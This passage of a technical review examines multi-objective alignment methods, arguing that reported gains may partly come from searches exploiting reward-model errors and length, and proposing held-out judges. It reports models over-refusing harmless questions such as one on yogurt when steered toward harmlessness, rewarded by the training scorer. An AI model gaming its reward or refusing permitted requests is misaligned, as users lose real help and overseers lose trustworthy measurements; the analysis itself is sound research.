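The comparisons with less restrained methods are more interesting. Each method received the same 100 choices:

| Rival method | Radiology summaries | Captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same preference model without the prior | 28.4% | 44.7% | 43.4% |
| DPO, training a new adapter for each reader | 37.9% | 7.9% | 36.1% |

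The figures are Bayesian Pairwise Merging's win rates, so a figure below 50% means the simulated reader preferred the rival. In all six cases, the method with more freedom to fit the choices won. It may have used that freedom to fit the reader's taste better, or to fit quirks of the language model playing the reader. Results from the same judge can't distinguish these explanations. With 500 comparisons, most of the gaps were smaller, and Bayesian Pairwise Merging beat DPO on radiology summaries.

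Shen and colleagues also had gpt-oss-20b judge the stories, and its judgments still favored the fitted mixture over the even one. But it wasn't a held-out judge, because it had scored 11 of the 16 rewards used to train the story experts. In a small human test, one of the researchers judged captions by two different descriptions, and their preference between the two fitted models reversed when the description changed.

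### Coefficients that change with the prompt and the layer

*Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) uses the scorer to select from a much larger set of possible models. It adds a small gating network that takes the language model's internal state at each layer as input and sets how much of each expert to use there. The mixture can therefore differ between a dangerous question and a safe one, and between layers within a single answer. The search adjusts the gating network's roughly one million weights while the experts stay frozen.

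The search keeps a population of 20 gating networks for two-objective tasks and 40 for three-objective tasks. In each generation, it creates new networks by combining and randomly changing existing ones, scores old and new networks on 1,024 prompts, and keeps those that add the most hypervolume. It runs for 30 generations on Beaver (helpfulness against safety), 80 on Summary (news summaries) and 105 on Assistant (harmlessness, helpfulness and humour). If each generation adds as many networks as it keeps, it scores about 600, 3,200 and 4,200 new networks on the three tasks, respectively. The three searches took 350 GPU hours in total, compared with 152 for training the experts.

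Evolutionary Soups then picks the network with the best recorded scores for the user's preference vector. On test prompts, the reward models used in the search gave Evolutionary Soups a higher average weighted score than Rewarded Soups on all three tasks: 0.776 against 0.750 on Beaver, 0.730 against 0.665 on Summary and 0.732 against 0.701 on Assistant.

Each generation uses a fresh set of prompts, which is a good defence against prompt luck. For scores between 0 and 1, Kong and colleagues bound the chance that an inferior network survives T generations by luck:

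chance ≤ ρᵀ, where ρ = 2 × e^(−2Dδ²)

D is the number of prompts per generation, and δ is how far the network's true score falls below the score it needs to compete. With 1,024 prompts and a shortfall of 0.05, ρ is about 0.012, so a network is very unlikely to get lucky for even two generations. For shortfalls below about 0.018, ρ is above 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. More importantly, the "true" score in this proof is the reward model's average over all prompts. A network that the reward model consistently overrates therefore counts as good, and selection on fresh prompts will keep favoring it.

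Kong and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "gains in measured utility should not be read as gains in true alignment". As a partial check, they had Claude Opus 4.5 rate three answers to each of ten Beaver prompts and report close agreement with the reward models. Across the thirty answers they print, the correlation between Claude's scores and the reward models' scores is about 0.85 for safety but about 0.53 for helpfulness. For example, the reward model gave a helpfulness score of 0.82 to an answer that wrongly denies that people can buy weapons illegally on the dark web, while Claude gave it 0.30.

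The thirty answers also don't represent what a user would get. A user's preference selects one gating network for all prompts, but the "highest-reward" answer was chosen by reward score separately for each prompt, so the network behind it changes from prompt to prompt. Claude rated no answers from Rewarded Soups, so the check can't show whether the lead over that method is real.

### The oracle experiment

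The case for prompt-dependent mixing rests partly on what Kong and colleagues call an oracle experiment. For each prompt, they try many sets of coefficients, score the resulting answers and keep the highest score. They compare the average of these maximum scores with the average score when the coefficients simply equal the preference vector:

```
oracle  =  average over prompts of (highest score among the coefficients tried)
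naive   =  average over prompts of (score with coefficients = preference vector)
```

For a preference of (0.4, 0, 0.6), the oracle raised the average by 7.3% on Assistant, from 0.8065 to 0.8656, and by 19.2% on Summary, from 0.5758 to 0.6864. Across all tasks and preferences, the gains ranged from 1.5% to 24.7%.

These figures are biased upward because the maximum is taken for each prompt before the scores are averaged. Averaging over many prompts normally cancels out luck, but here every prompt contributes its luckiest score. More prompts give a more precise measure of the bias but do not reduce it.

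Suppose ten sets of coefficients are equally good, and the scores of their answers to any one prompt vary independently around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the oracle's average score is about 0.677, a gain of 13% even though no set is better than another. In practice, similar coefficients often produce similar answers, so trying a hundred sets gives far fewer than a hundred independent chances at a high score. Apart from this correlation, the procedure is best-of-n sampling with coefficients in place of repeated samples. Zhou and colleagues left best-of-n out of their main comparison for this reason.

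Some of the gain may be real, because the best mixture may well differ between prompts. A single better mixture for all prompts might also explain part of it, since the preference vector isn't necessarily the best set of coefficients.

The results for users who care about only one objective suggest that luck matters too. With all the weight on Summary's third objective, there is no trade-off to adjust, and the naive choice is the expert trained for that objective. The oracle still gained 19.0%. The usual argument for prompt-dependent mixing, that risky questions need more caution than safe ones, can't explain this gain. Other experts might summarise some articles better, but an evolved gating network could in principle exploit that, and the evolved system scored only 0.935 on this objective on test prompts, compared with 0.970 for the single expert. This comparison is only suggestive, because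 these scores use a different scale from the oracle's and the search was optimising hypervolume rather than this objective.

Kong and colleagues treat the oracle as an upper bound on what a prompt-aware method could achieve, and a biased maximum can serve as a loose upper bound on scores. They also say the variation in the best coefficients between prompts verifies that no fixed mixture can be best everywhere. That premise is plausible, but the experiment doesn't verify it, because random error alone would make different coefficients score best on different prompts.

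Either of two controls would measure part of the bias. Researchers could choose the coefficients using one answer, then score a second answer generated with the same coefficients. They would need to turn on random sampling, because the published settings use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and would produce the same answer again. Or they could have a second scorer rate the chosen answer.

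The controls measure different things. In the example with ten equally good sets of coefficients, let the standard deviation of 0.05 combine real differences between individual answers (0.03) with scorer errors specific to those answers (0.04). The expected gains are:

| Answer that gets scored | Scorer | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen answer | The one that chose it | 0.077 |
| The chosen answer | A second one with independent errors | 0.028 |
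| A new answer with the same coefficients | Either | 0 |

A system gets the gain of 0.028 only if it generates and scores ten answers every time. The gain of zero on a new answer shows that the chosen coefficients are no better than the others. But a new answer doesn't remove the scorer's errors about a style of writing. Detecting those errors requires scoring a new answer with a second scorer, and scoring the naive baseline the same way.

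### Evolving the adapters themselves

*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses no trained experts. Its search starts from small random LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, and changes them by adding random noise to their weights and sometimes averaging two adapters. Each adapter has about 6.8 million weights. The search evaluates 32 adapters in each of 50 generations, for a total of 1,600 evaluations, each on 256 prompts. It also keeps an archive of the best adapters found in different regions of the score space, and this archive held 187 adapters on average at the end.

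Three scorers guide the search. A reward model rates helpfulness, Llama Guard 3 (a classifier that labels responses safe or unsafe) rates harmlessness, and 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, stand in for honesty. The final evaluation reuses some of these and adds others. The main rival is ORPO, a method that, like DPO, trains directly on comparisons:

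| Test | Use during the search | EvoPref | EvoPref, safest adapter | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, judged by Llama Guard 3 | Same scorer | 91.2% | 93.8% | 89.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 100 of the 817 questions | 53.3 | 54.9 | 51.5 |
| MT-Bench, judged by GPT-4 | None | 7.62 | 7.53 | 7.58 |

The safest adapter leads ORPO by 4.1 points under Llama Guard, the safety scorer that guided its selection, but trails slightly on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 judges. This could reflect score inflation, or a real safety gain with a small loss in quality, since MT-Bench measures the general quality of conversations. On HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts, 91.2% of the safest adapter's responses were safe, compared with 86.4% of ORPO's. This suggests that the safety gain carries over to new prompts, but it doesn't by itself rule out a style of response that safety classifiers overrate.

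The TruthfulQA result has a simpler problem, which is that the search used the same 100 questions in every generation, so lucky answers to them could accumulate. EvoPref's lead of 1.8 points over ORPO is about 15 of the 817 questions, and gains on the 100 search questions alone could account for all of it. Reporting the score on the other 717 separately would settle this without running any more models.

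EvoPref's MT-Bench lead over ORPO is only 0.04 on a ten-point scale, although Guo and colleagues found it statistically significant over 30 runs. The MT-Bench result is better evidence that the search didn't damage general quality than the safety result is, because GPT-4, the MT-Bench judge, played no part in the search. The results don't include the unmodified Mistral model that the search started from, so readers can't tell how much the search improved it.

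### Whether merging limits exploitation

The methods differ in what they adjust after any expert training and in how they use scores to do it:

| Method | What it adjusts | Selection or fitting | Final scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups, fixed coefficients | Nothing | None | Usually the reward models that trained the experts |
| Bayesian Pairwise Merging | 16 to 29 coefficients | One fit to 10–500 choices | Mostly the simulated readers who made the choices |
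| Evolutionary Soups | About 1 million gating weights | Hundreds to thousands of candidates, 1,024 new prompts per generation | The same reward models on new prompts |
| EvoPref | About 6.8 million adapter weights | 1,600 evaluations, 256 prompts each, plus 100 fixed questions | Some of the same scorers and some new ones |

A defender of merging can argue that most of these methods have little room to exploit a scorer, because a mixture of a few experts can only recombine what those experts already do. Reinforcement learning, or a search over whole adapters such as Model Swarms, can find new behaviour.

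The Evolutionary Soups results give this argument some support. The paper's three tasks have eight objectives between them, and for a user who cares about only one objective, Rewarded Soups uses the matching expert. After trying hundreds or thousands of candidates, the evolved system beat the matching expert on only one of the eight objectives, by 0.004. If the mixtures had made it easy to raise a single reward much further, the search would probably have found a way, even though it was optimising hypervolume. Kong and colleagues describe the experts as a limit on the rewards their method can reach. On Assistant, MORLHF, which has no such limit, scored higher on average, at 0.746 against 0.732.

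But a search that can't go far beyond its experts still keeps their faults. Shen and colleagues trained their experts without a KL penalty, so nothing in the training objective held them close to the original model.

Scorer error can also make up a large share of the reported gain in a narrow search. In the selection model from the previous section, it accounts for half of the gain whenever true quality and scorer error vary equally, however small both are. Restricting the candidates reduces both their real differences and the scorer's errors, so it increases the real share of the gain only if it reduces the errors more.

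Newer merging methods also loosen the restriction on purpose. Kong and colleagues compared their full method with a version that uses the same coefficients at every layer. On Beaver, allowing each layer its own coefficients raised the hypervolume from 0.654 to 0.807 with LLaMA-2-7B and from 0.871 to 0.888 with Qwen2-7B. They present these gains as evidence that the method reaches better trade-offs, but the extra freedom could also have let the search select for more of the reward models' errors.

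Scoring both versions with a held-out judge would help to separate these explanations. If layer-by-layer mixing showed about the same improvement under that judge, the added freedom would have produced real quality. If the improvement shrank much more than the simpler version's gains, the tighter restriction would have been limiting exploitation. None of the three papers includes this comparison. EvoPref's MT-Bench result is a reason not to assume that the extra improvement is exploitation, since its search had far more freedom than merging and still matched ORPO under a judge it hadn't used.

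## A close reading of the Model Swarms result

*Model Swarms* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025) describes a search that can score hundreds of thousands of candidates for a single objective, compared with the 1,600 adapters scored in EvoPref's search. The paper reports that its method beats rivals by "up to 14.6% in controllability", as measured by the same scorers that guided the search. It is a good test case because half of each steering score measures length, so a reader can work out roughly where this circularity matters. In another of the paper's experiments, people judged the results of a search.

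### How the search works

Model Swarms adapts particle swarm optimisation, a technique from 1995. Many candidate solutions, called particles, move through a search space, and each one's movement depends partly on the best positions found so far. Here each particle is a LoRA adapter for Gemma-7B, and its position is the adapter's list of weights.

The search needs some starting experts and a utility function, which can be any procedure that gives a model a single number. Feng and colleagues made ten experts by fine-tuning Gemma-7B on ten different sets of instruction data, such as code and scientific literature. They didn't train any of the ten to be wordy or brief. The search then runs as follows:

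1. Pick random pairs of experts and take a random point on the line between each pair, until there are 20 particles.
2. Give each particle a velocity that points toward another particle, chosen at random.
3. Score every particle on the validation prompts. Record the best position that each particle has found, and the best and worst positions that any particle has found.
4. Update each particle's velocity and move it.
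5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the overall best hasn't changed for ten iterations, or for at most 50 iterations. Return the overall best.

Step 4 uses these formulas:

```
new v  =  [a r1 v + b r2 (p - x) + c r3 (g - x) - d r4 (w - x)]
          / (a r1 + b r2 + c r3 + d r4)

new x  =  x + λ × (new v)
```

Here x is the particle's position, v its velocity, p its own best position, g the overall best and w the overall worst. The first term keeps some of the old velocity, the next two pull the particle toward p and g, and the last pushes it away from w. The coefficients a, b, c and d set the strength of each term, and r1 to r4 are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. The step length λ shrinks by 5% per iteration.

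For example, a single weight might have x = 0.20, v = 0.10, p = 0.30, g = 0.60 and w = 0, with coefficients of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. If the four random numbers are equal, they cancel, and the new velocity is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.23. With a step length of 0.5, the weight moves from 0.20 to 0.315, mostly because of the pull toward the overall best. The same arithmetic applies to every weight in the adapter.

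If a particle goes five iterations without beating its own best, the algorithm puts it back at that best position with a velocity of zero.

One run scores at most 1,020 candidates, but Feng and colleagues also tune the search. They list 1,350 combinations of the four coefficients and the step length, carry out up to 200 to 1,000 runs with randomly chosen combinations, and keep the best-scoring model. Two hundred runs can score up to 204,000 candidates and a thousand runs about a million, although runs that stop early score fewer. The search scores every candidate for an objective on the same validation prompts, whereas Evolutionary Soups drew new ones for each generation.

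Keeping the best run noticeably raises the scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the reported model answered 60.5% of the validation questions and 58.3% of the test questions correctly. The average run scored 55.7%, which is below the best rival method's score on either set (57.5% and 56.8%). Someone who runs the method only once shouldn't expect to match the published result.

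### A large search over nine numbers

The paper contrasts its "proactive search" with the passive merging of other methods, but the algorithm as written also produces only mixtures of existing adapters. Each move adds multiples of the differences between existing positions, so every particle remains a weighted combination of the ten original adapters, with coefficients that sum to one. Because the sum is fixed, only nine of the coefficients can vary independently, however many weights the adapters contain.

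These coefficients, unlike those in Rewarded Soups, can be negative or larger than one. A particle can therefore move past the best expert, or away from a bad one, instead of staying between them. This seems to produce some new behaviour. On four question-answering datasets, Feng and colleagues looked at the questions that every starting expert got wrong. After the search, at least one resulting model answered 44.8% of them correctly, although some of those answers may be lucky guesses.

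With so few free parameters, the earlier selection formulas for independent candidates would overstate the pressure on the scorer. LoraHub, one of the rival methods, also searches for the coefficients of a mixture of adapters. On the verbose score described below, it reached 0.616 on the validation prompts, while the best single expert scored 0.650. LoraHub could have matched that expert by putting all the weight on it, so it evidently searched poorly here. Beating it is therefore weak evidence for Model Swarms, and DPO is the more demanding comparison.

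Like Model Swarms, the follow-up *Heterogeneous Swarms* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a pool of experts and a utility function. It also searches for the graph that determines which model passes its output to which.

### The steering experiment

Feng and colleagues used three scorers. The first, which they call general, is a public reward model, InternLM2-7B-reward. The other two are a verbose scorer that prefers longer, more comprehensive answers and a concise scorer that prefers short, direct ones. They ran a separate search for each scorer, using 200 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a collection of prompts for testing assistants. They then used the same scorer to score the winning model from each search on 550 other instructions, 400 from AlpacaFarm and 150 from a second collection, Koala.

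Each cell gives the validation score, then the test score:

| Method | General | Verbose | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best starting expert | 0.559, 0.562 | 0.650, 0.642 | 0.533, 0.490 |
| Equal average of all ten (Uniform Soup) | 0.625, 0.612 | 0.575, 0.572 | 0.550, 0.540 |
| PPO | 0.628, 0.574 | 0.618, 0.641 | 0.536, 0.527 |
| DPO | 0.627, 0.617 | 0.681, 0.682 | 0.611, 0.599 |
| Model Swarms | 0.646, 0.621 | 0.780, 0.770 | 0.651, 0.639 |

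The general column is the purest test of selection on a learned reward model, and Model Swarms gains very little on it. Its lead over DPO is 0.019 on the validation instructions but only 0.004 on the test instructions. Between the two sets, Model Swarms' score fell by 0.025 and DPO's by 0.010, so part of the drop may come from the Koala prompts. The extra 0.015 is what one would expect if the search had partly fitted the 200 validation instructions. Feng and colleagues describe the result as on par with the alignment methods, which is fair.

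The verbose and concise leads held up much better when the prompts changed. The verbose lead over DPO fell from 0.099 to 0.088, and the concise lead over DPO stayed at 0.040. A lucky choice of prompts therefore can't explain most of either lead.

Some of the comparison with DPO and PPO is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how the two were trained. The table also leaves out the original Gemma-7B, which was an instruction-following model before the ten rounds of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning made the model worse, some of the improvement over the starting experts may only recover that loss.

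### Where 14.6% comes from

The largest gain over the strongest rival is on the verbose score. It is 12.9% on the test instructions (0.770 against 0.682) and about 14.5% on the validation instructions (0.780 against 0.681). The validation gain is about a tenth of a percentage point from the headline figure, a difference that rounding in the published scores could explain. The headline figure therefore seems to come from the validation instructions, which the search used to pick its winner. The paper's other summary figure, an average improvement of 6.7%, matches the test scores, where the three gains over DPO are 0.6%, 12.9% and 6.7%.

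The difference between 12.9% and 14.6% is small and unimportant. A larger problem is that percentage gains need a meaningful zero, which reward model scores don't have. Adding 0.5 to every general score would add 0.25 to every verbose score and reduce the 12.9% gain to 9.4%, while leaving the lead of 0.088 unchanged.

### What the verbose and concise scores contain

The main text says that Feng and colleagues trained the verbose and concise reward models by adapting the general one. The appendix describes something simpler. They ran Gemma-7B on the validation instructions and recorded how long its answers were. An answer's length score is its percentile in that distribution, counted from the short end for the verbose scorer and from the long end for the concise one. The final score is the average of the length score and the general reward model's score:

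```
verbose score  =  (general + L) / 2
concise score  =  (general + 1 - L) / 2
```

L is the length percentile as a fraction, so 0.9 means longer than 90% of Gemma-7B's answers. Adding the two lines gives a check on this reading, because L cancels:

verbose + concise = general + 0.5

The check works only for a method that produces the same model whatever the objective. Uniform Soup is such a method, and its test scores fit exactly: 0.572 + 0.540 = 1.112, and 0.612 + 0.5 = 1.112. Data Merge, which trains a single expert on all ten datasets together, fits to within 0.001.

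The scores of SLERP, which merges the two best experts along an arc, fit equally well, so it probably produced the same model for all three objectives. Its general score was 0.316, the lowest in the comparison, but its verbose score was 0.611, higher than Uniform Soup's 0.572, because its answers were very long. Solving for L gives about 0.91 for SLERP and 0.53 for Uniform Soup. A model can therefore score fairly well on the verbose scorer with answers that score poorly on the general reward model.

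For Model Swarms, the two halves can't be separated in the same way, because each objective has its own winning model. The paper doesn't report response lengths, and it doesn't give the general scores of the verbose and concise winners. As an illustration, suppose both winners kept the 0.621 that the general search reached. The length halves would then be:

- verbose winner: 2 × 0.770 − 0.621 = 0.92
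- concise winner: 2 × 0.639 − 0.621 = 0.66

The verbose model's answers would on average be at the 92nd percentile of the lengths of Gemma-7B's answers, and the concise model's at the 34th. Most readers would notice a difference that large.

The assumption could be wrong, but the formula limits the error. Because L can't exceed 1, the verbose winner's general score must be at least 0.54, which is about 0.08 below the general winner's and well above SLERP's. If its general score is no higher than 0.621, the best in the table, L is at least 0.92. For the concise winner's general score, the same reasoning gives a minimum of only 0.28, which is too low to be reassuring.

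### Length and quality

As with the word counter described earlier, the circularity is nearly harmless for the length half, because a user who asks for longer answers wants more or less what a length percentile measures. The scores on new prompts are therefore enough to confirm that part of the gain.

Feng and colleagues describe the verbose scorer as preferring "longer and more comprehensive" responses, but the percentile rises as much with repetition as with a new and relevant point. Only the general half of the scorer could score the two differently.

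The general score comes from an ordinary reward model, so new prompts can't remove its errors. If the model overrates a certain kind of padding, a search that rewards length will have many chances to find it. Because length and the general score are weighted equally, moving up ten percentile points in length offsets a loss of 0.10 on the general score.

The Model Swarms lead over DPO could come from either half of the score. If DPO's two steered models kept its general score of 0.617, their length halves would be 0.75 and 0.58, and nearly all of the lead would come from length. But DPO's verbose model could also have written answers as long as the Model Swarms model's, at the 92nd percentile, with a general score of only 0.445. Its average would still be 0.682, but the lead would come entirely from the reward model's quality score.

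The first explanation seems more likely to me because, in the table, Model Swarms had almost no advantage over DPO when the general score was the only target.

 
Two more columns, one for average length and one for the general score of each steered model, would settle the matter.

### Two endpoints instead of a range

Each search maximises one fixed scorer, so the experiment involves no preference vector. It produces a verbose model, a concise model and a general one, with nothing in between. In terms of the three claims separated at the start, the results support (a), that the method raises the given scores. They support (b) only in the limited sense that changing the objective from concise to verbose changes the outcome in the right direction. On the earlier assumption that both winners have a general score of 0.621, each would do badly on the other's scorer:

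| Model | Verbose score | Concise score |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose winner | 0.770 | 0.351 |
| Concise winner | 0.482 | 0.639 |

Feng and colleagues suggest filling the gap by interpolating between the two winners with a number from 0 to 1 that the user sets. This is Rewarded Soups with two searched models as the experts. It may well work, but they don't test it, so there is no front to plot and no controllability score to calculate.

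The Model Swarms paper also notes that most rivals, such as SLERP, do well on one of the two scorers but not the other. For a method that returns the same model every time, this follows from the formula, because its verbose and concise scores must average (general + 0.5) / 2, which is 0.56 for a general score of 0.621. The two Model Swarms winners average 0.70 on their own scorers because they are different models. DPO, which can also train a different model for each scorer, averages 0.64.

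None of the baselines uses a prompt that asks for a long or short answer. In its appendix, Model Swarms considers two ways to control length, capping the number of tokens and penalising the token that ends an answer, and rejects both because they can cut off or damage the text. An instruction such as "answer in two sentences" avoids both problems and takes almost no effort to add, so it would have been a more useful comparison than several of the merging methods.

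### The human-interest experiment

The same paper contains a better-checked search. Thirteen annotators nominated 16 topics that interested them, including electric vehicles, Asian food and PhD applications. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote 50 instructions per topic, 25 for the search and 25 for testing. The search scorer was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which rated each answer from 1 to 10 after seeing one good answer by a human author. Feng and colleagues then compared the models from before and after the search in three ways:

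| Check | Result after the search | Role in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's ratings on the test instructions | 17.6% higher | Search scorer, new prompts |
| Factuality, measured with a tool called Facts&Evidence | 17.0% higher | None |
| Human comparison with the starting experts | 70.8% wins | None |

Using Gemini to rate responses to the test instructions guards against a result that depends on which instructions the search happened to use, a risk that could be considerable with only 25 per search. But these ratings can't show whether the search exploited a preference specific to Gemini. One reason to suspect it did is that one of the ten starting experts was trained on answers written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. If Gemini 1.5 Flash favors text that resembles Gemini 1.5 Pro's, the search could have raised the ratings by moving models closer to that expert.

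The factuality tool doesn't obviously share that problem, but it measures something narrower than the quality of an answer. Its results are most useful for ruling out that the search raised ratings by producing confident falsehoods. The gains were uneven. On legal AI, Gemini's rating rose from 6.36 to 7.60, while factuality rose only from 0.46 to 0.48. On luxury cars, factuality rose from 0.12 to 0.30, which is a big improvement but still a low score.

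The human comparison is the strongest of the three. It used 25 instructions on each of 16 topics, so the 70.8% win rate corresponds to 283 wins in 400 comparisons. The paper reports that the searched models were as good or better in 85% of cases, which implies about 60 losses; the remaining comparisons were ties. The searched models won 24 of 25 comparisons on each of their two best topics, and on the hardest they won 11, tied 7 and lost 7.

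The printed examples suggest why people agreed with Gemini so often. Asked how Brazil's economy affected the 2016 Olympics, a starting expert wrote sentence after sentence saying that the crisis made it difficult to attract athletes, sponsors, tourists and investors. The searched model's answer had headings, a budget figure and an account of inflation. When the starting model has such an obvious fault, even an imperfect scorer can find a real improvement. But the Gemini ratings and the win rate are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show what share of the 17.6% is real.

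The human evaluation has several limitations. All 13 annotators were internal researchers. Three of them rated the same topic, PhD applications, and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62, meaning their agreement was 62% of the way from chance to perfect. Feng and colleagues report no agreement figure for the other 15 topics. Each topic also has so few judgments that a single one moves its win rate by four points.

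Annotators were asked which response was better "in the broadest sense possible", and were told not to worry about facts they were unsure of and not to penalise answers that were partly cut off. The last instruction is reasonable when a token limit caused the cut, but it removes one disadvantage of long answers. If the searched models wrote longer answers, as they did by design in the verbose search, the comparison would have favoured them slightly.

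People compared the searched models only with the starting experts, so the 70.8% doesn't show that Model Swarms beats DPO or any other rival. No human judges rated the verbose and concise models. A reader who wants a thorough answer might prefer the verbose model's answer to DPO's or might find it padded, and the reward-model scores don't show which.

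## Re-scoring with held-out judges

The *Model Swarms* experiments include no outside check on the verbose and concise models, and most of the fronts discussed so far lack one too. One check that is cheaper than human comparison is to re-score the models' existing answers with a held-out judge, a scorer that played no part in training, search or tuning.

### The protocol

1. Fix the models. Every method keeps the settings, checkpoints and preference vectors behind its published plot.
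2. Choose one unseen scorer for each objective, before looking at any of its scores.
3. Score the answers behind every point of every front, and the starting model's answers to the same prompts.
4. Redraw the plot with the new averages, joining the points in their original order of preference weight.
5. Compare the two plots for ranking, shape and direction.

The ranking is the order of the methods, from the outermost front to the innermost. The shape is how far each front extends and whether it bunches up or doubles back. The direction is whether each held-out score still rises as the weight on its objective increases. A Spearman correlation for each objective can measure this.

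Researchers should keep every point on the new plot, even those that now score poorly. A user who asks for 30% harmlessness gets the model that the original search picked for that preference. Removing that model because of a low held-out score would mean using the judge to select models. Hypervolume ignores such points if they are dominated, but the inner product counts them.

Two scorers rarely use the same units, so subtracting one score from the other usually means nothing. One solution is to measure each gain in standard deviations of the starting model's scores. Suppose the search scorer gives the starting model an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and the steered model an average of 1.2. The held-out judge gives the starting model an average of 3.0, with a standard deviation of 2, and the steered model an average of 4.2. The gain is 1.2 standard deviations under the search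 scorer and 0.6 under the judge, so half of the gain remains under the judge.

Even a completely real gain can shrink by half under a held-out judge, because random errors spread out the judge's scores and the gain then spans fewer standard deviations. This shrinkage should affect all methods about equally. If a new method keeps 40% of its gain and older ones keep 70%, a larger share of the new method's gain probably came from the search scorer's errors.

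### Re-scoring MAESTRO and its rivals

Lee and colleagues ran this kind of check on their method, MAESTRO, and on several competing methods, including Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups and Rewards-in-Context (RiC). MAESTRO trains a single LLaMA-2-7B model with reinforcement learning and puts the preference into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". As training proceeds, MAESTRO shifts its focus toward the preferences the model currently performs worst on.

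All the methods used the same two training scorers, GPT-2 reward models trained on the helpful and harmless parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Lee and colleagues re-scored the same answers with one new reward model per objective, both on HH-RLHF and on BeaverTails, a safety dataset whose prompts are harmful requests. The new harmlessness scorer was Harmless-RewardModel, a public model from the Aira project.

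MAESTRO's front stayed outermost on both datasets, while RiC's fell well inside the fronts of the reinforcement learning methods. Lee and colleagues conclude that RiC had fitted the particular reward models instead of the objectives behind them. RiC learns to write answers that match target scores from those models, so it depends heavily on how they assign scores.

This is surprising if one expects imitation to exploit a scorer less than reinforcement learning does, but RiC also generates new text to imitate. In its later rounds, it generates 20,000 answers at a time and filters answers with a threshold at the 70th percentile of each reward. Whether a method is called imitation or reinforcement learning is evidently a poor guide to how much of its gain depends on one scorer.

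RiC was also behind before the re-scoring. Under the training scorers, the hypervolumes for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails were 10.59 for MAESTRO, 9.48 for Bone Soups, 8.79 for Rewarded Soups, 7.72 for Panacea (another single-model method) and 6.60 for RiC. A weak method should also do badly under a new judge, so RiC's position is evidence of overfitting only to the extent that it fell further behind. Lee and colleagues chart the held-out fronts but don't report their hypervolumes, so the size of that fall is unclear.

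The result for MAESTRO is easier to interpret. Its lead can't come only from quirks of the two GPT-2 scorers, unless the new scorers share those quirks. The charts don't show whether the lead shrank.

### The yogurt question

On HH-RLHF, every method led models to refuse harmless questions, such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?", when the preference leaned toward harmlessness. The training scorer rewarded these refusals, but the held-out scorer penalised them. Under the held-out judges, the harmlessness-heavy half of every front got worse on both objectives.

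Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison because refusal is usually the right response to its prompts. That makes sense for ranking the methods, but the HH-RLHF result may matter more for judging controllability. When users asked for more harmlessness, the model refused to discuss yogurt, and the training scorer rated this as an improvement. Comparing only the rankings would have missed this, since MAESTRO was outermost either way.

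Lee and colleagues note that the same refusal gets a positive score from one scorer and a negative score from the other. The important comparison is between the refusal's score and the score of an ordinary answer to the same question, since the sign means little by itself. The fall on both axes suggests that one scorer rates refusals above ordinary answers and the other rates them below.

The scorers' disagreement also doesn't show which one is wrong. A refusal to discuss yogurt harms nobody, so a scorer that measured only harmlessness might rate it as highly as a good answer. The held-out scorer may be measuring some general quality in addition to harmlessness. It makes sense to side with it here because the refusal is obviously useless. In less obvious cases, people would have to read the answers and decide.

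Another measurement suggests that the scorers may exaggerate the conflict between the two objectives. Lee and colleagues took answers from a model that had not been optimised with either reward model and checked how often the two training scorers ranked a pair of answers in the same order. They agreed on 26.0% of pairs on HH-RLHF and 26.1% on BeaverTails, while unrelated scorers would agree on about 50%. HH-RLHF includes many innocent questions, so it should have less real conflict than BeaverTails. Repeating the count with the two held-out scorers would show whether the conflict comes from the answers or from the training scorers.

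### A second judge for engagement

Changing the judge can also change how large a gain appears. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents MAHALO, which gives a language model a separate output layer for each objective and mixes the layers' predictions according to the user's weights. In one task, the model had to solve maths problems accurately and explain them engagingly.

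Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, chose the more engaging answers for 7,930 training pairs. After calibration, it agreed with human labels of engagement 75.8% of the time. The main evaluation also used a calibrated model to judge engagement. The share of answers it judged engaging rose from 50.1% for the original model to 87.3% for MAHALO with equal weights.

When GPT-4o judged engagement instead, it rated 84.2% of the original model's answers as engaging and 96.8% of the trained model's. The trained model's lead fell from 37 points to 13, but GPT-4o was much more lenient toward the original model, which left at most 16 points to gain. Unengaging answers fell by about 80% under GPT-4o, compared with about 75% under the first judge.

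The second judge therefore supports the claim that engagement improved, but doesn't show how much. A stricter instruction to GPT-4o, or a direct comparison of the two models' answers, would avoid the ceiling. GPT-4o also isn't a held-out judge for the tutoring dialogues, because it labelled the examples that trained the reward models.

### Tracking the gap during optimisation

A re-scored plot compares two scorers at one moment. If the search scorer gives a model 72 out of 100 and the held-out judge gives it 28, the search scorer may be too generous or the judge may be strict. Following both scores while the model changes helps to separate these explanations. Each score is true quality plus an error, so if both use the same scale:

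gap = search scorer's error − held-out judge's error

Subtracting the judge's score from the search scorer's cancels out true quality and leaves the difference between their errors. A judge that is always 20 points too strict adds 20 points to this gap at both the start and the end, so its strictness can't make the gap grow. If the gap grows by 15 points, the search scorer's error has risen by 15 points relative to the judge's.

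*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) tracked such a gap in models trained on rubrics. A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer to a prompt. A judge marks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. GPT-4o mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, it and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers to questions from a separate benchmark. Sonnet is a stronger model from another developer and cost at least 20 times as much per token.

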